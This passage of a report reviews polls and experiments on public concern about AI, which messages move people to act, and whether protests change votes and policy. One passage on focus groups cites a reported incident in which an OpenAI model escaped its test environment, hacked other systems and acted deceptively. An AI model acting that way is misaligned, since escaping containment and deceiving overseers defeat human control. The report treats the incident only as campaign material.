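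Preferences varied by country. The preference for safety was not statistically significant in China, Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than everyone else. A legislator who mostly meets such people could easily underestimate public support for putting safety first.

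The 12-point gap is much smaller than the 61-point gap in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), in which 80 percent of American voters put protecting the public first and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. The questions are not equivalent, but the contrast suggests that many of the 80 percent hold this preference weakly.

People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025, American voters were split among the technology industry itself (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A bill that gives the job to one of these may lose the support of some people who favor regulation in general.

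### How high they rank it

Navigator Research asks Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. Navigator found that no other issue had grown as much over the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

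Polls that allow fewer choices give much lower figures. In July 2026, the news outlet Puck (2026) published a poll that asked American voters for the biggest issue facing the country and then the second biggest. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts for the one issue Congress should make its top priority.

| US survey, 2026 | Issues each person could pick | Share picking AI |
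|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, battleground districts, May | 1 | 1% |
| Puck, July | 1 | 2% |
| Puck, July | 2 | 4% |
| Navigator Research, August | 5 | 11% |
| Navigator Research, October | 5 | 21% |

By the summer, about one in nine Americans ranked AI among their top five issues, and almost none ranked it first. An issue that someone ranks fifth is unlikely to decide their vote. The single-choice polls came before the autumn rise, so they cannot show whether more people ranked AI first after it.

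Salience rose more than concern, which grew by only two points on Pew's measure between 2025 and 2026. AI even became more popular in the final month of Navigator's series. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 percent unfavourably in September. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) put the figures at 46 and 45 percent in early October. Some of that change may be sampling error. Still, people can make AI a priority because they want the government to promote it, and Navigator's question does not distinguish them from people who want it restrained.

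The best European evidence on priority is older, from a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57 percent worried about its effect on jobs, and 60 percent about its effect on human relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable. If so, a politician could respond to those pressures with a jobs programme and do nothing about AI.

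### What the polls cannot show

In May 2026, 77 percent of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. That month, 1 percent of likely voters in Navigator's battleground districts made AI their top priority. Both results can be accurate, because the first question asked about AI alone and respondents could call it urgent without weighing it against other issues.

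Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, especially when they have no firm view. The statement that AI requires regulation is prone to this effect. In the Lundgren and Tallberg study, even proposals with less popular features scored above the midpoint when people rated them one at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg treat this as a sign of broad support, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same scores. The paired comparisons are more informative because respondents have to reject one proposal to choose the other.

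Some people form an opinion only when asked. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave a view on it. Few people have had reason to study AI policy. A survey of all 50 US states, published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found more worry about too little regulation than about too much in every state, but more than a third of respondents were unsure about the right approach. Answers can also conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 US adults, the most common view was that AI development should slow down, but most respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so a legislator could cite the poll for or against a restriction.

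Concern about AI also appears much lower when people have to think of the danger themselves than when a survey asks them about it. In the 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, about three in four American voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that only 9 percent of people in Britain would mention AI when asked to name possible causes of extinction, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons. Differences between the two countries are probably too small to explain this gap.

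A closed list can also hide an issue entirely. BPC Action's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) asked 1,500 people to choose Congress's top priority from eleven issues, none of which was AI. Anyone who cared most about AI had to choose something else or say they were unsure.

Stated willingness to act is a poor guide to action. Many of the Dutch who intended to sign the petition against cruise missiles, for example, never did. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) said that the public was ready to mobilise, and identified five groups of people who were worried about AI and, by their own survey answers, inclined to civic action. These groups may be good places to look for recruits, but their size is weak evidence of how many people would take part.

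### Feeling powerless

Dutch sympathisers were more likely to march if they believed marching would have some effect. Surveys on AI suggest that many people feel they have little influence over it, though most of the questions are about private life. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had. Seismic's respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected that fear with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A truck driver in Minnesota who expected self-driving trucks to replace him told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

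Voters who do think of politics may not know whom to support. In July 2026, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it, and thought AI companies had too much influence over politics. Many people also doubt that their government is able to regulate AI. In the KPMG study from 2023, only 49 percent of Americans and 45 percent of Britons were confident that it could, compared with 86 percent in China.

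None of these questions measures whether people think their own march, call or vote would help. Someone can distrust both parties and still expect a senator to respond to a thousand phone calls.

### Misjudging what others think

People may also stay quiet because they mistakenly think they are in a minority, which is known as pluralistic ignorance. The best evidence of this concerns the climate. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans whether they supported several major climate policies and what share of other Americans did. Support ranged from 66 to 80 percent across the policies, but the average guess ranged from 37 to 43 percent.

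Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap worldwide. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people thought that 43 percent of others in their country would.

Guessing may explain part of these errors, because people with no idea tend to answer near 50 percent, which makes a large majority look smaller than it is. But guessing would not push the average answer below 50 percent, as happened in both studies. A stronger objection to the worldwide survey is that people may overstate their own generosity, so a guess of 43 percent could be closer than 69 percent to the share of their neighbours who would really pay. This objection applies less to the American study, because supporting a policy in a survey does not involve a promise to pay.

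There is little comparable evidence on AI, because the main polls ask people for their own opinions, not to guess other people's. People could greatly underestimate how many others are worried, since using AI is more visible than worrying about it. Boudreau found that 55 percent of Americans used AI tools at least once a week, and a worried person whose colleagues use chatbots might conclude that nobody else minds. But news outlets often report that most people are worried. Pollsters could cheaply test this by adding a question to an existing survey that asks what share of the country wants more regulation of AI. If the average guess were far below the actual 66 percent, publicising that figure might persuade people who are waiting for others to act. If the guess were about right, campaigners would have to look for another obstacle.

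## Experiments on messages about AI

Surveys of opinion about AI reveal little about what would get people to act. Researchers can test that by giving different messages to similar groups and comparing what each group says or does next. In the experiments so far, short messages have changed opinions about AI quite easily, at least for the length of a survey. There is much less evidence that they change behaviour, partly because few researchers have measured it. The results are also relevant to a dispute among campaigners over whether to warn the public about extinction or about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs.

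### Three speeches about jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read no political statement. Everyone else was randomly assigned to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician.

The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic speech predicted profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. None of the speeches mentioned extinction or any other danger outside the economy.

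Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, so one asked politicians to promote the technology, one to protect workers from it, and one to do both. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each speech moved these figures. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

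| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign to promote AI | Would sign to do both | Would sign to protect workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | (−1.3) | (+0.6) | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | (+1.3) | (−1.4) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | (+0.8) | (−0.9) | (+0.8) | (+0.9) |

The pessimistic speech increased support for government action the most, but it hardly changed how many people would sign anything. The margin of error for its effect on willingness to sign is about 2.5 points either way, so a modest increase is still possible. On this evidence, a politician who convinces voters that AI threatens jobs will increase support for government action but recruit few new activists.

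When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, which may have helped to erase the effect. Reading a three-paragraph speech once is also unlikely to have much lasting effect, whereas real campaigns repeat their messages.

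### Does politicising AI put people off?

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is a stronger claim than the results support. The pessimistic speech is the closest of the three to what a campaigner for regulation would say, and it did not reduce willingness to sign.

The optimistic speech reduced petition signing, mostly by lowering support for the workers' petition. Ordinary persuasion would explain this result, since people who have just read that AI will create jobs have less reason to demand protection from it. Nearly all of the balanced speech's effect came from people who would otherwise have signed the petition to promote AI. Combined support for the other two petitions stayed about the same, so campaigners for regulation have no reason to regret the effect.

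The speeches were also barely partisan. The politician had no party, and each respondent read only one speech, so nobody saw two sides argue. 84 percent of respondents said the survey had no political leaning, and the rest split evenly between calling it left-wing and right-wing. If a real party took up AI, its own voters might sign more readily and its opponents less readily, but this experiment could not have detected that.

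The American results give the subtitle some support, since the optimistic and balanced speeches each cut willingness by 5.1 points. The falls in Germany and Italy were between 1.4 and 3.0 points and not statistically significant, although the differences between countries could also be due to chance. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness by 6.7 points, but with so many subgroups to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance.

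The experiment's timing is another reason for caution. In late 2024 a speech about AI was a novelty, and the parties had said little on the subject. AI has since become a higher priority for many Americans, who may now react differently to a politician who raises it, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

### Willing to sign, and signing

Across all four groups, almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, and 320 people did. That is just under 3 percent of the sample, or about one in 15 of those who had said they would. In the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, about seven in ten of the people who intended to sign did so.

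The survey's design probably explains part of the difference. Saying yes took one click, but the link to Change.org appeared only on the final screen, after further questions, because the polling company would not allow it earlier. Signing also meant taking a public position, and people became more moderate when they did so. The balanced petition received 52 percent of the real signatures, the workers' petition 36 percent and the petition to promote AI 12 percent. In the control group, however, slightly more people had said they would sign the workers' petition than the balanced one.

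Battiston and colleagues calculate that if the whole US population signed at the same rate, the petition would get 6.8 million signatures. But a campaign would first have to show it to every American, which would take most of the effort.

The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so the experiment cannot show whether any speech changed how many people signed. It was also too small to do so. If one in 15 willing people signs, a three-point fall in willingness means about two fewer signatures per 1,000 people. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 100,000 people in each group. Most researchers instead ask only about intentions, which may be a poor guide to action, since 14 out of 15 people who said they were willing to sign did not.

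### Which harms move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which harms would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

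Like the paired comparisons in the seven-country survey, this method forces people to choose. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, which suggests that some catastrophes are easier to campaign on than others. The weapons messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

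A ranking of messages does not show how many people each one would persuade to act. In one set of four, the best message might persuade 30 people in 100 and the worst 27. In another set, the best might persuade three and the worst none. The two rankings would look the same, although a campaign could use any message from the first set and none from the second. The test also had no control group and gave participants no chance to act.

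Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written messages about existential risk might also have raised that theme's score.

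People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test climate advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did pictures of floods.

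The closest thing to a direct test for AI is a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its 3,467 British participants read about different harms from AI, and the lab scored each harm by how willing people then were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction came last again, this time in an experiment that compared separate groups. Job losses did only moderately well, which suggests that they came first in the American test partly because that test had no environmental theme.

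More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, about nine times the rate in the three-country experiment. The petitions, countries and dates all differed, but the size of the gap suggests that how researchers present a petition can affect signing more than the message that precedes it. News also affected participants' written answers, which expressed more anger about child safety during the week when the chatbot Grok was in the headlines for producing fake nude images.

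The Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab both have a stake in the subject. Two of the four people who wrote up the American test work for Seismic, and the other two work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They argue for a strategy built on everyday harms, which the test supports. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its fundraising page on Manifund, Social Change Lab promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use, and lists as a possible failure that messages may work only in a controlled setting. Because Social Change Lab wants any message that works, it has less reason to favour a particular answer, which is one more reason to give the British trial greater weight.

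### When warnings of extinction work

Critics of extinction warnings have often complained that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

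The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about problems such as bias and job losses than about the end of humanity. This is good evidence that one fear does not displace the other in readers. It does not settle whether the two compete for news coverage or legislators' time, which are limited.

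Other studies also find that people will believe the warning if someone makes the case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk and debate at Harvard University in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

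In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of readers were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophe after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56 percent were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no control group, and 93 percent of the readers already believed that the risk should be a global priority.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the research firm replaced the warnings with the story of a real incident involving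 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version, for example, included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result suggests that warnings of catastrophe may have done badly in 2025 partly because campaigners had few real events to point to.

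None of these studies measured what people did afterwards, and believing in the danger is clearly not enough to make people act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll in which 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Why extinction may fail to move people

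Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people cling to their existing worldview and dismiss the threat, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI. When Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) had 21 laboratories repeat one of the theory's classic experiments, thinking about death had no detectable effect. Reading about catastrophe also made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more afraid of it, rather than leading them to dismiss the threat.

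The anti-nuclear movement is an obvious counterexample, since it drew huge crowds to protest weapons that could have killed them all. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to people who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and had often lived through the bombing of their own cities. That is a fair reply, but it implies that the obstacle is the unfamiliarity of a threat rather than the prospect of death.

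Another proposal is that people underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid progress in AI unbelievable. Psychologists have demonstrated the bias many times since the 1970s. But someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, so the bias cannot easily explain why messages about job loss outperform messages about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. The effect is well established, but remembering information is quite different from acting on it politically. People also seem to act on AI for reasons other than self-interest. The speeches in the three-country experiment changed views on policy without making respondents more afraid for their own jobs, and Social Change Lab found that concern for others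 helped move people to act.

The best-supported explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. This fits both the focus groups and the Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement of May 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide became linked to a chatbot.

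*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a 2024 experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, supports the same conclusion. Participants read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. If this explanation is right, messages about extinction are weak only while they lack examples, and each serious accident would make them stronger.

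The evidence on anger is mixed. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. The lab had expected this, and had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement in a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence. But the trial assigned people to different harms rather than different emotions, so those already inclined to act may have been angrier. The University of Kent's *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* summarises research on X posts in which outrage predicted how widely a petition spread but not how many signatures it got. In the three-country experiment, the balanced petition aroused the least anger and fear but received the most real signatures.

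### Would a campaign about jobs make AI safer?

Even if jobs, children and the environment mobilise more people than extinction does, a campaign about them would not necessarily win rules on catastrophic risk, because a government could meet most of the public's demands without addressing the largest risks. Retraining or better unemployment benefits might satisfy someone who fears losing a job, and moving a data centre might satisfy its neighbours, but these measures would not make an advanced AI system less dangerous.

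Trippenbach and colleagues call their answer spillover. A law that responds to chatbot-related suicides could require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, protect whistleblowers and accept liability for harm. Officials could later apply the same powers to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that spillover might not happen, because a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots or provoke the industry into fighting back.

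Much depends on how legislators write the law. An audit of how a chatbot treats teenagers will not show whether the underlying model can help someone build a biological weapon unless the law requires auditors to check. Still, giving an existing regulator a new task is usually easier than creating a regulator.

The focus groups offer some support for the spillover argument. Whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, participants backed six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a way to shut a system down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these policies to the general idea of more regulation. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince most people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support a testing law.

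Approving of a policy is much easier than fighting for it. When lobbyists try to weaken the testing requirements in a long bill, the people most likely to notice and call their senators are those who fear what an untested system might do. An experiment could examine this by showing people a message about either jobs or extinction, inviting them to write to their legislators about a specific testing bill, and counting the letters a month later.

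Even that experiment would measure only the average response, while a small group often does most of a movement's work. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and they regard its members as unusual. Campaigns need unusual people as well as large numbers, which is part of the later dispute over whether to build a mass movement at all. If a warning of extinction led one reader in 1,000 to spend years working on the problem, it could do more for a testing law than a message that persuaded 100 of those readers to sign a petition. None of these experiments was large enough, or ran for long enough, to detect such a rare response.

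## Experiments and natural experiments on protest

Message experiments usually end with the survey. Researchers who study protest can also ask who marched and check how the area later voted. In some studies, they randomly gave people information about an upcoming protest. Others are natural experiments, in which something nobody controlled, usually the weather, made some protests bigger than others. There is fairly good evidence that peaceful protest can change votes. The evidence is more mixed on what gets people to protest and on whether disruption helps.

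### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Hong Kong's democracy movement used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other participants they thought were planning to. The true share was 17 percent. On the day before the march, the researchers told that figure to a random two-thirds of the 1,234 students. Two weeks after the march, they asked all of them whether they had gone. The published percentages imply these numbers of marchers:

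| Student's guess about the others | Learned the true figure | Did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too high | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students who learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had thought became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march, while those who learned that fewer did became 6.4 points more likely. Students therefore treated their peers' participation as a substitute for their own, as free riding would predict. The fall is significant only at the 10 percent level. The rise is statistically stronger, but its comparison group included only one marcher. Only 37 students marched in total, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

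The researchers relied on the students' own reports of whether they marched. They tested the students' honesty with indirect questions and found that many hid their support for political violence but not their dislike of the Chinese Communist Party, so few are likely to have lied about joining a legal march.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Once a march is big enough to show the movement's strength, extra people add little. The students also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, someone who wants to be seen as a committed democrat shows more commitment by joining a small march. They expect the opposite pattern where all protest is illegal, because a crackdown is then almost certain and each person is safer in a larger crowd.

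German adults, like the Hong Kong students, were less likely to protest when they expected more people to turn out. For *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert followed 1,510 people in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne through the global climate strike of September 2019, and gave a random subset information that changed how many others they expected to attend. Each percentage-point rise in expected turnout lowered a person's own chance of attending by 0.67 points on average. This effect cannot hold for large changes in expectations, because only 11 percent of the sample attended their local rally and a 17-point rise would reduce that to zero.

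Free riding also affects election campaigns. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, worked with a major party in a Western European country that had been e-mailing its volunteers that everybody was going from door to door. In an earlier survey, 37 percent of party members said they planned to canvass, but the median supporter guessed 10 percent. The researchers told a random half of 1,411 supporters the survey figure, and the party's canvassing app recorded how many doors each person knocked on. The control group averaged 35 doors and the informed group 22, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect came from people with weak ties to the party.

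This result complicates the hope that people would act on AI if they knew how many others shared their concern. People may feel safer expressing a view when they learn that others agree, but learning that others are already acting can give them a reason to stay at home.

### When friends bring people back

The prospect of a large crowd can also attract people. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters before two rallies by the far-right party Alternative for Germany and the left-wing counterprotests. The rallies took place in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for each side. A high forecast for their own side made right-wing respondents 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and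 left-wing respondents 5.8 points more likely. The forecast for the other side made no clear difference.

The researchers think the left-wing respondents had more social reasons to go. They knew more people who protested and were more likely to call protests fun. The Berlin counterprotest had a procession of nightclubs and the Erfurt one had a free pop concert, while the right-wing rallies offered only speeches. Most Germans also approved of the counterprotesters. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them experimentally. They also mainly measured whether people intended to go, since few respondents sent in the photographs that would have proved they went.

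*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) reports a second Hong Kong experiment, which provides better evidence on friends. In 2017, the researchers offered some students 350 Hong Kong dollars (about 45 US dollars) to help estimate the size of the July march, which required attending it. The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. A year later, without payment, the students who had received the offer were still about 5 points more likely to march than the others.

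The effect lasted only among students who had received the offer along with at least half of the participants from their subject and year. The offer raised attendance the following year by about 8 points where three-quarters of those participants had received it, but had no effect where almost nobody else had. Students in the groups with many offers also made more new or closer friendships with politically active people, while their political beliefs changed little. Having classmates with the same offer did not affect who marched the first time, so friends seem to matter most for whether people come back.

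Expecting a large turnout thus tends to discourage people from joining a march when the other marchers are strangers who can succeed without them, and when the march is one of a long series. It is more likely to attract people when they know the other marchers, enjoy the event or expect approval for going. A campaign about AI recruits mostly from people who have never met an activist, so it should probably ask them to bring a friend and spend less effort telling them that thousands are coming.

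### Using rain to measure what protest achieves

A conservative county will tend to have a large conservative rally and then vote Republican, even if the rally changes nobody's mind. To separate the two, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest and has no other connection with the vote. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. The movement held its first big national rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, so organisers could not move them to a drier day. The method has four steps:

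1. From weather records for 1980 to 2008, the researchers calculated how likely each county was to have at least a tenth of an inch of rain on an April day.
2. They compared counties that had a similar chance of rain but differed, by luck, in whether it rained on the day of the rallies.
3. They measured how much smaller the rallies were in the wet counties, and how much lower the Republican share of the vote was there in the 2010 congressional elections.
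4. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in attendance. If rain kept away 0.05 percent of the population, for example, and the Republican share was 0.95 points lower, each 0.1 percent of the population that protested would be worth 1.9 points.

The estimate of 1.9 points implies that each additional protester brought in more than one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democratic members were more likely to retire if it had not rained on the local rally.

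Madestam and colleagues think the Tea Party rallies mattered because people met there and went on to form local groups. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies later had more Tea Party activists and gave more money to the cause. This fits the Hong Kong evidence that a first march has lasting effects when people make friends through it. The results fit poorly with the theory that protests work by informing politicians of what the public already thinks. Differences in turnout caused by one day's weather don't reflect a district's opinions, and the effect on how members of Congress voted did not fade as they learned more about their voters.

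The calculation assumes that rain affected the election only by changing how many people protested. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), the political scientist Jonathan Mellon challenges this kind of assumption in general by listing 194 variables that other researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could be another way for rain to affect the outcome. The objection is strongest for studies of seasonal rainfall, which can affect harvests and incomes. A single wet day in April is unlikely to change an election 19 months later except through the rally. But rain could have made the rallies shorter, gloomier and less attractive to television crews as well as smaller. If so, the estimate overstates the effect of each extra protester, though it would still show that a successful rally mattered.

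Another problem is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties may amount to only a few weather systems. One of these could have passed over places that were turning away from the Republicans anyway. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall from other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no such rallies. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the actual rally date did.

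The Tea Party also had advantages that a movement about AI may lack. National organisations such as FreedomWorks supported it. Its protesters knew how to vote because one of the two main parties was much closer to their views than the other, whereas people worried about AI have no such obvious choice.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow found that counties near peaceful protests gave Democratic presidential candidates an additional 1.6 to 2.5 percent of the vote. Peaceful protests also drew the attention of the press and Congress to civil rights, especially when the police or White mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, journalists and politicians talked more about crime and riots.

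For the peaceful protests, Wasow compared counties near a protest with similar counties farther away. This assumes that no unmeasured difference between them also affected votes. It is weaker evidence than a comparison based on chance differences in weather, because activists may well have chosen places where opinion was already shifting.

Omar Wasow used rainfall to study the violence that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that the violence shifted White voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percent, and probably won Richard Nixon the presidency. His estimate assumes that rain in those days affected the November election only through the violence. But rain could also have kept people away from peaceful vigils and marches for King, and the method cannot easily separate their effect from that of the violence. The range is also so wide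 that the claim about Nixon is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

Violence does not always produce a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that Los Angeles voters became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 riot. They studied local votes on a local issue, whereas much of the White electorate in 1968 saw the violence only in the news.

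Later studies have used the weather to examine other American protests. Felipe González and Magdalena Larreboure found that the Women's March of 2017 increased the vote for female candidates in the 2018 congressional elections. In *Do Protests Work? A Critical Review* (2025), the independent researcher Michael Dickens gave most weight to natural experiments like these and concluded that peaceful protests probably work. That seems right, but the published effects are probably too large on average, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The studies also examined famous national protests, so their results may be a poor guide to the effect of a small protest, such as 50 people outside an office.

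Votes are also only a step towards policy. Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies of climate activism and found strong evidence of effects on public opinion and news coverage, but much less evidence of effects on policy or the environment.

### Disruption and the radical flank effect

Protest might win concessions because it is hard to put up with, or because it shows how many people are unhappy. *Friday on My Mind*, a study of protest size and government concessions, points out that these explanations lead to opposite advice. Activists should disrupt as much as they can without violence if the pressure matters, but if numbers matter, they should build a broad coalition, which disruption might drive away.

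Extreme protests can reduce support for a cause. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protests, such as those for animal rights or against abortion. Some protesters behaved moderately, while others blocked highways or damaged property. Participants thought the extreme protesters less moral, identified with them less and supported their movement less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. The dilemma is that extreme actions are also good at attracting publicity.

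Yet extreme groups may help moderate ones. The radical flank effect is the change, positive or negative, that a movement's more extreme groups cause in support for its moderate groups. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984, when he showed that White donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more militant ones became prominent. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

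Outside the laboratory, Social Change Lab commissioned three polls around the April 2022 protests of Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. Its members blockaded oil depots while another group, Extinction Rebellion, also protested. The polls surveyed about 2,000 people each, before, during and after most of the protests. They found that 56 percent of the public opposed Just Stop Oil's actions and 18 percent supported them, but support for the group's goals did not fall. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 percent, though the rise may have been due to chance.

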